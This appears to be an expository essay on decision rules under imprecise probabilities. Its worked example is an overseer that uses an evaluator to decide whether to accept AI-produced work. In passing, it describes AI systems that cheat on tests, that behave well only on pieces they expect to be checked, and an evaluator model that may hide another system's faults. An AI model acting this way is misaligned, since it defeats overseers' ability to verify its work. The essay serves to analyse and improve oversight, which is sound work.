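Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption if the overseer draws test pieces at random from the same stream of work it will later accept. It is doubtful when a developer replaces the system that produces the work. The developer built the new system to be different, so its mistakes and the old system's mistakes are not random draws from the same pool.

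Suppose an automatic test's f rises with each more capable model, and the overseer uses the highest f among nineteen earlier models as a 95% limit for the next one. The next model will always exceed that limit, so the actual coverage is zero. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often on METR's tests, which is consistent with this worry.

To fix this, the overseer has to sample the new system's own work and check it by a method the overseer trusts, because collecting more data on old models isn't enough. Such checking is hardest when the system is very capable. Even a fresh random sample is not enough if the system can tell which pieces the overseer will check, because it can behave well on those and differently on the rest.

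## Rules for choosing when the probabilities form a set

However well the set of distributions is built, the overseer still needs a rule for choosing when the distributions disagree. In the acceptance example, f can be anywhere from 0 to 1/6, so "accept if passed" is worth between −0.81 and 0.855 per submitted piece, while declining is worth 0. Several rules have been proposed, and they lead to different choices.

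The differences are easier to see with a third option. Suppose the overseer can ignore the evaluator and pay for a full audit of every piece. The audit never makes a mistake, so it brings in 0.9 per piece, and it costs 0.6. If V(d, f) stands for the expected value of option d when the false-pass rate is f:

V(accept, f) = 0.855 − 10f
V(decline, f) = 0
V(audit, f) = 0.3

Each of these is linear in f, so its best and worst cases are at f = 0 or f = 1/6.

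The rules also assume that f doesn't depend on which option the overseer chooses. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, calls this act-state independence. It is a safe assumption about a coin, but an AI system may change what it submits once it learns how the overseer decides.

### Maxmin and the axioms behind it

In this notation, the maxmin rule picks the option d with the highest value of:

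min over f of V(d, f)

This is 0.3 for the audit, so an overseer that would otherwise decline now chooses the audit.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which preferences lead a person to choose this way. They proved that a person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions exactly when the person's preferences meet five conditions:

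- Weak order: the person can rank any two options, and the rankings are transitive.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lotteries between A and C are better than B and others are worse.
- Monotonicity: an option that does at least as well as another in every state doesn't rank below it.
- Certainty-independence: mixing two options with the same sure payoff, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged.
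- Uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a lottery between them is at least as good as either.

If the person also prefers some option to another, only one set of distributions fits their preferences.

Ordinary expected utility theory has a stronger version of certainty-independence, in which the order has to survive mixing with any third option, sure or not. Gilboa and Schmeidler's objection is that the stronger version ignores hedging. To see why, suppose someone offers the overseer a bet against the evaluator. It costs 0.6 per submitted piece and pays 66 each time the evaluator passes a bad one, so:

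V(bet, f) = 66 × 0.1f − 0.6 = 6.6f − 0.6

The bet is worth −0.6 at f = 0 and +0.5 at f = 1/6. Now the overseer tosses a fair coin to choose between one of its original options and either the bet or the audit.

| Option | Value at f = 0 | Value at f = 1/6 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.855 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept or bet, by coin toss | 0.13 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
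| Decline or bet, by coin toss | −0.30 | 0.25 | −0.30 |
| Accept or audit, by coin toss | 0.58 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Decline or audit, by coin toss | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Declining is better than accepting when the two are compared alone. Mixing each with the bet makes accepting better, because the bet pays most when accepting loses most. This reversal violates the stronger condition. Mixing each with the audit can't reverse the order, because the audit's payoff is certain and so doesn't offset the losses from accepting.

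The axioms don't determine which set the person uses. An overseer whose evidence allows f to be as high as 1/6, but who always acts on the worst case up to 0.08, satisfies all of them. *Axiomatizing Local Asymptotic Minimax Risk* (2026), which applies the axioms to statistical estimators, therefore adds an axiom of "maximal caution" so that the researcher considers the worst of all the cases. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) derives maxmin from a similar condition, that a cautious person doesn't choose an uncertain option if it beats a sure payoff under some of the distributions but not others. This caution is a choice about how to act in such cases, and evidence about the evaluator can't show that it is right.

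The rule's best-known failing is that one extreme member of the set can determine the choice by itself. Suppose twenty experts estimate f, and the overseer's set contains all their estimates and every average of them. Nineteen experts say 2%, which makes accepting worth 0.655, and one says 1/6. A maxmin overseer declines, and would still decline if 999 experts instead of nineteen had said 2%. If the dissenter had said 8%, the overseer would accept.

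A sufficiently bad distribution in the set can also make maxmin useless. If the set includes a distribution under which the system has already compromised the company, and the company loses 100 whatever the overseer does, then accepting, declining and auditing all have a lowest value of −100. Maxmin can't choose between them. Puppe and Schlag (2006) studied a related problem for the version of maxmin that uses payoffs without probabilities. They found that John Milnor's 1954 axioms for that version require a person to consider the worst state only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If some states are always worse than all the others, a person can ignore them without violating the axioms. This suggests that an overseer could leave out a catastrophe that none of its options affects.

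### Weighting the worst case against the best

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between pessimism and optimism. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he meant it for situations where the evidence is too sparse to assign any probabilities, so he applied it to outcomes. Economists now apply the same formula to sets of distributions. The decision maker picks a weight α for the worst case and chooses the option with the highest score:

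score of d = α × (lowest value of d) + (1 − α) × (highest value of d)

The score for accepting is 0.855 − 1.667α. An overseer that can only accept or decline accepts if α is below about 0.51. If it can also audit, it accepts only if α is below 0.33 and audits otherwise. Setting α to 1 gives the maxmin rule.

The evidence about the evaluator doesn't determine α. The score for accepting equals its expected value at f = α/6, so setting α to 0.51 is equivalent to setting f to the break-even rate of 0.0855. An overseer that refused to pick one value of f because it couldn't defend the choice will find it just as hard to defend a value of α.

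The rule isn't equivalent to one probability across all options, though, and this can cost money. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if the evaluator passes the next bad piece and another pays 1 if the evaluator catches it. With α at 0.4:

value of the "pass" ticket = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.10
value of the "catch" ticket = 0.4 × 5/6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.93

An overseer that judged each ticket separately would pay 0.09 for one and 0.93 for the other, spending 1.02 on a pair that always pays 1. The same can happen with any α below 1/2, because the overseer is optimistic about f being high when it values one ticket and about f being low when it values the other.

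Hurwicz also found that four plausible conditions force a rule to consider only the best and worst cases. The conditions are that preferences are transitive, that an option that does better in every state is better, that it doesn't matter which state brings which payoff, and that it doesn't matter whether we count two states with equal payoffs as one. Suppose an option pays 0 in two states and 1 in a third. If we merge the first two states, the option pays 0 in one state and 1 in the other. Swapping these payoffs gives an equally good option. If we then split the merged state again, this option pays 1 in two states and 0 in the third. Under these conditions, a policy that succeeds in one state out of three is therefore as good as one that succeeds in two.

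That is hard to accept, and the 2020 account of Hurwicz's work concludes that looking only at the extremes is too restrictive. It also points out that the four conditions contradict each other if we add the rule that an option is strictly better when it does better in one state and no worse in any other. In the acceptance example, looking only at the extremes does no harm, because the values change linearly and the middle cases add nothing.

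### Minimax regret

Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish their rule from minimax regret, which they credit to Leonard Savage. An option's regret at f is how far it falls short of the best available option at that f:

regret of d at f = (highest V(e, f) among the available options e) − V(d, f)

The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Available options | Largest regret of accepting | Largest regret of declining | Largest regret of the added option | Choice |
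|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, decline | 0.81 | 0.855 | none added | Accept |
| Accept, decline, audit | 1.11 | 0.855 | 0.555 | Audit |
| Accept, decline, bet | 1.31 | 0.855 | 1.455 | Decline |

With two options, the overseer compares the 0.81 it might lose by accepting with the 0.855 it might give up by declining, and accepts. The decision is close, because the overseer would decline if the upper limit on f were above 0.171 instead of 1/6. Setting the limit at 1/5 would therefore reverse this choice, but not the maxmin choice.

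The last row of the table shows the rule's main failing. Adding the option to bet against the evaluator changes the rule's choice from accepting to declining, even though the overseer doesn't take the bet. The bet would have gained 0.5 at f = 1/6, so accepting now has more regret there. Declining has its largest regret at f = 0, where the bet doesn't help, so that regret stays the same. Maxmin and Hurwicz's rule avoid this problem because they score each option without reference to the others.

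Such a switch violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It can't happen with one distribution, since minimising regret is then the same as maximising expected value. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses violations of independence to identify when a person perceives ambiguity. This helps interpret people's choices, but it gives an overseer no reason to think the switch is wise. A vendor that wanted the overseer to decline could cause the switch by offering an extra bet that it expects nobody to take.

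Minimax regret has a more practical form if the overseer can randomise. If it relies on the evaluator for a random third of submitted pieces and audits the rest, its largest regret is 0.37, compared with 0.555 for auditing everything. The mixture helps because auditing and relying on the evaluator do badly at opposite ends of the probability range. Under maxmin, the overseer has no reason to mix here, since any reliance on the evaluator lowers the worst case below 0.3.

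The regret rule treats every f in the set alike, including values that barely fit the test record. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives each distribution a weight and multiplies the regret under that distribution by it. One possible weight is the scaled likelihood used for the likelihood cut-off. After n catches and no misses, this weight is (1 − f)^n.

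With these weights the overseer can start from every f between 0 and 1. Before any tests, the largest regret from accepting is 9.1, and the overseer declines. After ten catches, the largest weighted regret is 0.13 for accepting and still 0.855 for declining, so it accepts. But three catches would have been enough, which is fewer than any of the three ordinary priors required and very lenient for a decision where one bad piece cancels a hundred good ones.

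### Rules that only rule options out

Each of the rules so far ranks all the options. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance only remove options, and may leave one or several.

- E-admissibility keeps d if, for at least one f in the set, V(d, f) is at least as high as the value of every other option.
- Maximality, the rule DiGiovanni starts from, removes d if some other option e is better under every distribution, that is, if min over f of [V(e, f) − V(d, f)] > 0.
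- Interval dominance removes d if the lowest value of some other option is above the highest value of d.

When the overseer can only accept or decline, all three rules keep both options. When it can also audit, all three remove declining, because it is worth 0.3 less than auditing for every value of f. They keep the other two options because accepting is best if f is below 0.0555 and auditing is best if f is above that. The other rules don't choose declining either when an audit is available.

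The three rules can differ when there are more options. Suppose a stricter evaluator passes only 90% of good work and has the same unknown f as the first. Relying on it is worth 0.81 − 10f, which under every distribution is 0.045 less than relying on the first evaluator, so maximality removes it. Interval dominance keeps it because its highest value, 0.81, is well above the lowest value of every other option. Interval dominance compares only the options' ranges, so it ignores the fact that the values of relying on the two evaluators depend on the same f and rise and fall together.

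Interval dominance takes less computation than maximality when there are many options. According to Troffaes, n options require 2n calculations of a lowest or highest value under interval dominance and n² − n under maximality. For 100 possible policies, that is 200 against 9,900. Every option that survives maximality also survives interval dominance, so an overseer with a long list can use interval dominance to shorten it before applying maximality. The philosopher Henry Kyburg apparently introduced interval dominance, according to *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011).

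Maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are two options. Troffaes shows that they can differ when there are more, using six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. Four of those bets are enough to show this.

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
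| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Maxmin chooses bet 5, but bet 5 is not the best bet at any probability of heads. Bet 2 is better when that probability is below 40%, and bet 3 is better when it is above 40%. At exactly 40%, bets 2 and 3 are each worth 2.40, which is more than bet 5 is worth. E-admissibility therefore removes bet 5, while maximality keeps it because no single bet is better than bet 5 at every probability.

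Troffaes thinks this counts against maximality. Someone who takes bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 with probability 80% can expect 2.40 on either heads or tails, which is more than the 2.35 from bet 5. If we count such lotteries as options, maximality removes bet 5 too, and the two rules agree again.

E-admissibility has the opposite failing, because it removes a sure 2.35 but keeps bet 1, whose expected value could be as low as 1.12. The argument from lotteries works only if the decision maker can use one, and a regulator or a hospital may find it hard to defend a decision made by tossing a coin. An overseer that can't randomise may reasonably want a compromise that is never the best option but is always close to it.

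### What to do when several options remain

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi thought that an ideally rational person can face a choice with no best option. If probabilities or values are unresolved, more than one ranking of the options may be permissible. The overseer must still decide what to do with the code, even when no option is best.

The overseer can then apply a stricter rule to the options that remain. If those are accepting and auditing, it would audit under either maxmin or minimax regret. The order of the steps can matter. In Troffaes's example, removing every option that isn't E-admissible and then applying maxmin leads to bet 3, whereas applying maxmin alone leads to bet 5.

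The overseer can also test the evaluator further, and the remaining options determine which threshold for f matters. The overseer needs to know whether f is below 0.0555 if the audit is available, or below 0.0855 if the only alternative to accepting is declining. Under Walley's model with s = 2, accepting would be the only option left after 35 catches without a miss in the first case and 22 in the second. The rule permits the overseer to keep auditing while the tests go on.

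Under the permissive rules, such testing can only narrow the choice or leave it unchanged, because, as Troffaes notes, the set of acceptable options never grows when the set of distributions shrinks. Maxmin lacks this property. When the upper limit on f falls, an overseer without an audit can switch to accepting, an option it had previously rejected.

When the rule permits more than one option, the overseer can also choose on grounds other than expected value, but it should decide in advance which grounds count. Otherwise the rule would let a manager under pressure to ship accept on Monday and audit on Tuesday with the same evidence. Choices that are linked over time raise further problems.

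### Softening the worst case

Two newer models reduce the influence of extreme distributions without ignoring them. The smooth model, which Klibanoff and colleagues published in 2005, puts a probability distribution over the members of the set. It then averages their expected values after transforming them with a function φ:

value of d = average over f of φ(V(d, f))

If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary Bayesian averaging. If φ flattens as values rise, poor results count for more than good ones. One example is φ(v) = −e^(−λv), where a larger λ means more aversion to ambiguity, with the probability spread evenly over f from 0 to 1/6.

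| λ | Sure payoff that is as good as accepting |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | +0.02 |
| 1 | −0.09 |
| 10 | −0.53 |
| 100 | −0.76 |
| no upper limit | −0.81 |

The results range from the Bayesian answer to the maxmin one. An overseer with λ above about 0.19 declines, so in this case even slight aversion to ambiguity is enough to change the decision.

Variational preferences, which Maccheroni and colleagues introduced in 2006, keep the worst case but add a penalty c that makes less credible distributions count for less. As *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) explains, the decision maker maximises a penalised worst case:

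value of d = min over f of [V(d, f) + c(f)]

Suppose the overseer's best guess is that f is 5%, and it sets the penalty c(f) = 100 × (f − 0.05)². At f = 1/6, accepting is worth −0.81 and the penalty is 1.36, which sum to 0.55. The lowest sum over all values of f is 0.105, at f = 10%, so the overseer accepts if its only alternative is to decline. With a penalty half as large, the lowest sum is −0.145 and the overseer declines. If the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it, the model becomes maxmin.

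Both models handle the dissenting expert better than maxmin does, since an overseer can give an isolated estimate little probability or a large penalty. But they need more information than the set contains. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) prefers Hurwicz's weighting because it uses the set directly, without a prior over its members or a penalty function. An overseer that adopted a set because it couldn't justify a prior over f would still have to choose one to use the smooth model. The smooth model remains useful to someone who has a prior but distrusts it.

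### What the overseer has to value

| Rule | Accept or decline | With the audit available | What the overseer supplies besides the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Decline | Audit | Nothing |
| Hurwicz | Accept if α < 0.51 | Accept if α < 0.33, otherwise audit | The weight α |
| Minimax regret | Accept | Audit | A fixed list of options |
| E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance | Either | Accept or audit | A way to choose among what remains |
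| Smooth, even prior | Accept if λ < 0.19 | Audit | A prior and λ |
| Variational, best guess 5%, penalty as above | Accept | Audit | A penalty function |

Maxmin suits an overseer that must promise others a minimum average result and has an acceptable fallback. The promise is reliable only if the set contains the true probabilities, and the overseer must be willing to give up large possible gains for small guaranteed ones. In the acceptance example, it would choose an audit worth a sure 0.01 over an evaluator that might yield 0.855.

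An overseer that is accountable for rejecting useful work, as well as for allowing harm, has more reason to minimise regret. It should also control its own list of options, since outsiders could otherwise influence its choice by adding to the list. Hurwicz's rule requires the overseer to state explicitly how optimistic it will be, which may appeal to a board that wants one adjustable number. The board would have to value options together, rather than separately, to avoid overpaying for pairs of bets.

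E-admissibility suits an institution where someone must be able to defend each decision with a definite probability. Maximality is less strict. It rules out an option only when a single alternative is better under every distribution in the set, so it suits an overseer that trusts its own judgement to choose among the remaining options. The smooth and variational models are appropriate only if the overseer has some view of which error rates are more credible and wants that view to affect the decision. An overseer with a new system and ten test pieces may have no such view.

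## Updating the set when evaluators report

Every rule for choosing between accepting, declining and auditing starts from the set of distributions the overseer has at the time. An evaluator's report changes that set. The usual way to revise it is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately and keep all the results, a method that Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, call the generalized Bayes rule:

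lowest P(good, given the report) = min over the set of [P(good and report) / P(report)]

The highest value is the matching maximum. In the acceptance example, 90% of the work is good and f runs from 0 to 1/6. A pass raises the probability of good work to between 98.1% and 100%, and a fail lowers it to between 31% and 35%. Every member of the set moves in the same direction, though the overseer doesn't know exactly how far to move.

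### An evaluator that might reverse its reports

A report can also move members of the set in opposite directions. Suppose that 60% of the work is good. Accepting a piece is worth +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and declining is worth 0. An evaluator knows the quality of each piece and reports either the truth or its opposite. It could be a model that is hiding the faults of the system it checks. The overseer knows only that r, the probability of a reversal, lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

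| r | Chance of a "good" report | Chance of good work after "good" | Chance of good work after "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.93 |

The probability of good work is exactly 0.6 before the report and anywhere from 0.14 to 0.93 after either report. This is an example of dilation, which occurs when every possible observation gives an interval that extends beyond the old one at both ends. The statistician I. J. Good published an early discussion in 1974, after Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld had sent him an example. Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman worked out the theory in 1993.

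Accepting is worth 0.2 before the report. After either report, it is worth between −0.71 and +0.86, so a maxmin overseer declines and gets 0. Receiving the report therefore leaves the overseer 0.2 worse off per piece and gives it no usable information.

An overseer that foresees this would give up as much as 0.2 per piece to avoid hearing the evaluator. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that this conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result, due to Frank Ramsey and to Good, that free information is worth having before a final decision. The result still holds for each member of the set. If r is 0.1, following the evaluator is worth 0.5. If r is 0.9, doing the opposite is also worth 0.5. The report is not harmful under any member, but the best way to use it differs between members.

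The overseer's later choice also contradicts its earlier plan. Before the report, it can compare complete policies:

| Policy | Value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever the report | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Accept only after "good" | 0.6 − r | −0.3 |
| Accept only after "bad" | r − 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Decline whatever the report | 0 | 0 |

Under the maxmin rule, the overseer plans to accept every piece but declines once a report arrives. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, and it happens because the worst case changes with the report. After "good", the worst possibility is that r is 0.9, and after "bad" it is that r is 0.1, so the overseer acts as if r had both values.

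Even without dilation, hearing a report can lower the overseer's worst-case value. Suppose r is between 0.1 and 0.45, so that the evaluator is certainly better than a coin toss. The intervals, 0.65 to 0.93 after "good" and 0.14 to 0.55 after "bad", no longer contain the prior of 0.6, and the overseer accepts after "good" and declines after "bad". But the lowest value of that policy is 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 from accepting everything without hearing the report.

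But a report can't hurt a maxmin overseer that would otherwise decline. Such an overseer accepts after a report only if accepting has positive expected value under every member of the set, so the whole policy is worth at least 0 under every member too. This applies to the acceptance example, where the overseer would decline everything without the evaluator. The loss from dilation is therefore good work that the overseer would have accepted, which matters most for routine work with modest stakes.

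### Whether the set, the rule or the update is at fault

The philosopher Roger White thinks the problem lies in using a set of probabilities to represent ignorance. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, you know nothing about a proposition X. Someone writes whichever is true, X or not-X, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, covers the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, and tosses it. It lands with X showing. Your probability of heads was 1/2, and it now ranges from 0 to 1. White thinks seeing X is irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. He adds that you knew in advance you would end up with this interval, and that you should already hold an opinion you are certain to hold later.

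His claim that X is irrelevant is weak, because X is irrelevant only if its probability is exactly 1/2, just as the evaluator's report is irrelevant only if r is exactly 0.5. An overseer that doesn't know r can't assume it is 0.5. Experts who assigned different values to r would all start at 0.6 and disagree after the report, and none of them would have reasoned badly.

The argument about future opinions has more force, but it relies on treating the interval as the whole opinion. Each member satisfies White's requirement, because its probabilities after the two reports average to 0.6. The two possible resulting sets also differ, although their intervals match. The members that make the work probably good are those with a low r after a "good" report and those with a high r after a "bad" one. An overseer that later learned r would therefore draw opposite conclusions in the two cases.

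The choice rule is more responsible for the inconsistency. Under minimax regret, the overseer compares a possible loss of 0.71 from accepting with a possible missed gain of 0.86 from declining, and accepts after either report, as it planned. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both options after the report, so they allow the overseer to keep to its plan but don't require it. Changing the rule doesn't always prevent inconsistency, though. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that the smooth model also needs a special condition on beliefs to stay consistent. For example, an overseer that uses this model with the exponential function from the previous section, and divides its probability equally between r = 0.1 and r = 0.9, accepts before the report. If λ is above about 0.65, it declines after either report.

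Precise beliefs don't guarantee that a person will want more information either. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's argument assumes you are certain you will update by Bayes' rule. A person who maximises expected utility but isn't certain they will update this way can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant evidence.

The widening seems to describe the overseer's knowledge correctly. The loss comes from reapplying maxmin after each report, with a different worst case each time. To keep both the set and the rule, the overseer therefore has to change which distributions it includes, how it updates them, when it decides, or when it listens to evaluators.

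### Committing to the best plan in advance

The simplest remedy is to choose a policy before the report and stick to it. In the example, the best policy is to accept everything, which secures the 0.2. Grünwald and Halpern defend this kind of choice in *When Ignorance is Bliss*. They argue that someone with a set of distributions is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, and that doing so avoids dilation.

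With Elga's two bets, planning over the whole sequence was enough, because each step of the plan still satisfied the maxmin rule when the time came. Here, following the plan violates the rule as soon as the report arrives, so the overseer needs some way to bind itself to the plan. It also has to accept a piece after the evaluator has called it bad, when the probability that the piece is good may be as low as 14%. If the piece then does damage, the overseer will struggle to explain why it ignored the warning.

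A fixed plan also covers only the reports that the overseer foresaw. If the evaluator sends a working exploit instead of the bare word "bad", the overseer can check the exploit, and it would be foolish to follow a policy designed for unverifiable verdicts and accept the piece. Infra-Bayesian updating has the same aim as a fixed plan, but it works by recording with each distribution the value the plan would have had under the other reports.

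### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, change the set instead. They require dynamic consistency, meaning that if one plan will look at least as good as another whatever the overseer learns next, it must look at least as good now. They prove that an overseer who follows the maxmin rule at every stage and ignores branches that didn't happen is dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular and the overseer updates every member by Bayes' rule.

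A set is rectangular if combining the probability of each report from one member, the beliefs after "good" from a second and the beliefs after "bad" from a third always gives a member of the set. Any set that isn't rectangular has a smallest rectangular set containing it. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe this enlargement as adding experts to a panel until the set is rectangular.

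In the worked case, one new expert combines the 14% that follows "good" when r is 0.9 with the 14% that follows "bad" when r is 0.1. This expert thinks only 14% of all the work is good, although the overseer knows the figure is 60%. The lowest value of accepting before the report is now −0.71, so the overseer declines from the start. The overseer is now consistent and no longer gains by avoiding the evaluator, but it still loses the 0.2.

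Epstein and Schneider show the same drawback in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with green balls in place of yellow. In their version the probability of blue is between 1/6 and 1/2, and the bettor learns whether the ball is green before learning its exact colour.

| Bet | Lowest value at first | Lowest value if the ball isn't green | Lowest value at first, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 on red or green | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
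| Pays 1 on blue or green | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Both bets pay 1 if the ball is green. The original set therefore favours "blue or green" at first, although "red or green" will look at least as good whatever the bettor learns. The enlarged set removes this conflict by reversing the first preference, which is the usual preference in Ellsberg's problem. It does so by letting the probability of red range from 20% to 56%, even though that probability is known to be 1/3. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in such a case.

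They argue that rectangularity is natural in other cases, such as when someone's beliefs concern each next step separately. One of their examples is a quantity that moves up or down by one at each step. The probability of moving up lies in a fixed interval but may differ from step to step. An overseer would have beliefs of this kind if one audit gave it a range for the quality of passed work and an unrelated audit gave it a range for failed work. Any value in one range could then occur with any value in the other, so the set would already be rectangular. When one fixed r governs both reports, the overseer knows that the combinations added to make the set rectangular are false.

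Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. A set that is rectangular when evaluator A reports before evaluator B may not be rectangular when B reports first. An overseer that changed the order of its checks could therefore become inconsistent again.

### Dropping members that predicted badly

Another approach is maximum-likelihood updating, in which the overseer keeps only the members of the set that gave the report the highest probability. A "good" report is most probable if r is 0.1, and a "bad" report is most probable if r is 0.9. After either report, the overseer concludes that the work is good with probability 0.93 and accepts it.

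This recovers the 0.2, but it exposes the overseer to a sure loss. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the work is good. Before the report, the overseer values the ticket at 0.60, so it would sell it for 0.61. Afterwards it would buy the ticket back for 0.92, whatever the evaluator had reported, and so lose 0.31. Gong and Meng list sure loss, along with dilation, among the phenomena that can arise from updating a set.

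One of their examples is the puzzle of the three prisoners. The authorities have picked one of prisoners A, B and C at random for parole and will execute the other two. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of B and C who will die. If A is the one to be paroled, nobody knows how the guard would choose between the names. Updating every member of the set changes A's chance of parole from 1/3 to a range from 0 to 1/2, whichever name he hears. Maximum likelihood updating raises it to exactly 1/2, again whichever name he hears, so A knows before asking that the answer will raise his estimate.

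Gong and Meng argue that no automatic rule can supply the missing fact about how the guard chooses, and that picking an updating rule is a judgement the user has to defend. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) treats dilation as a reason to study rules that narrow the set instead. It also shows that updating each member by Bayes' rule can't do this reliably, because when there are finitely many possible reports, the interval never narrows for all of them.

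A likelihood cut-off is milder. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, call the cut-off α, so the 10% cut-off used earlier for f is an α of 0.1. Setting α to 1 keeps only the maximum-likelihood theories, and lower values keep more of the set. Epstein and Schneider reapply the cut-off to the whole record whenever new data arrive, so a theory discarded early can return.

In the worked case, a "good" report is 72% as probable under r = 0.9 as under r = 0.1, so a 10% cut-off would remove nothing after one report. The overseer accepts only if α is above 0.83, and at that level it rejects possibilities on almost no evidence.

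Heyen (2014) identifies a related anomaly, in which a maxmin chooser who discards theories in this way comes to prefer a bet on an ambiguous urn to the same bet on a risky one. With α at 0.9, the overseer would think a piece at least 70% likely to be good after any report from the unknown evaluator, but would stay at 60% after a report from an evaluator it knew to be tossing a coin. Ignorance about the evaluator would therefore make the work look better. Heyen offers two modifications of the method that avoid the anomaly.

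Cut-offs become more reasonable as reports accumulate. If 58 of 100 reports are "good", the record is less than 1% as probable under r = 0.9 as under r = 0.1. But a 10% cut-off would still leave values of r up to about 0.64 in the set, so the overseer would go on declining. Like any inference from pass rates, this one depends on the overseer being right about how much of the work is good.

More data can widen the set for a while. In one example from *Learning Under Ambiguity*, each urn holds five balls. A coin toss permanently fixes the colour of one ball, and someone replaces the other four before every draw in a way the observer doesn't understand. The probability that the fixed ball is black starts at exactly 1/2. After five draws, three of them black, it is between 0.4 and 0.8 if α is 0.1. If α is 0.001, the interval is wider after twenty draws than after five, and it narrows only with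 larger samples.

### Testing the evaluator before listening to it

The overseer can also refuse to use an evaluator's reports until it has tested the evaluator on pieces of known quality. Bayes' rule alone can't narrow a set whose members each assign probability 1 to a single value of r, so the overseer needs either a cut-off or members that spread their probability over a range of values, such as those in Walley's model.

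In Walley's model with s = 2, the highest mean of r after n correct reports is 2/(n + 2). The table shows what a new report on an unchecked piece is then worth to a maxmin overseer.

| Correct reports in tests | Highest mean r | Response to a new report | Lowest value | Change from not hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Decline | 0 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.67 | Decline | 0 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | Accept only after "good" | 0.10 | −0.10 |
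| 3 | 0.40 | Accept only after "good" | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | Accept only after "good" | 0.27 | +0.07 |
| 10 | 0.17 | Accept only after "good" | 0.43 | +0.23 |

Four tests are enough to make the evaluator useful. An overseer that starts from r between 0.1 and 0.9 and uses the 10% cut-off needs six. In both cases, the overseer learns more about the evaluator's reliability from a few checked reports than from a hundred unchecked ones.

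Testing is usually harder than in the example, where the same r applies to good and bad work and the overseer can therefore test the evaluator on good pieces alone. When the false-pass rate is a separate unknown, the overseer again needs pieces it knows to be bad. The evaluator's reliability also has to stay the same. According to *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity*, the standard models of learning with a set imply that ambiguity disappears when all the data come from one urn. Epstein and Schneider show that it need not disappear when part of the urn keeps changing, as an evaluator's blind spots may change from one system to the next.

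Until the tests are finished, the overseer has to act as if it hadn't heard the evaluator, which again requires a commitment. This commitment is easier to defend than a promise to accept work whatever anyone reports, since the overseer can point to a missing test. It also guards against a party that would send unverifiable reports on purpose to make the overseer decline. If the work can wait, the overseer can still use the early reports, because updating by Bayes' rule gives the same result whether the reports or the tests come first. For example, it can hold a piece that the evaluator called good, run four tests and, if the evaluator gets them all right, accept the piece with a probability of at least 75% that it is good.

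## Infra-Bayesian decision making

Infra-Bayesianism offers another remedy for dilation, which keeps the original set of distributions and attaches extra information to each one. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the theory in a series of posts that began in August 2020. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel, writing as Diffractor, credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems. The podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about the work. The notation in the original posts is now obsolete, and the first post directs new readers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025).

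### Learning when no hypothesis is exactly true

Kosoy and Appel were mainly concerned with non-realizability, where none of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of them does. Diffractor argues that this assumption can't hold for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and may contain other, more complex agents. An overseer has the same problem whenever the system it supervises is too complicated for it to model.

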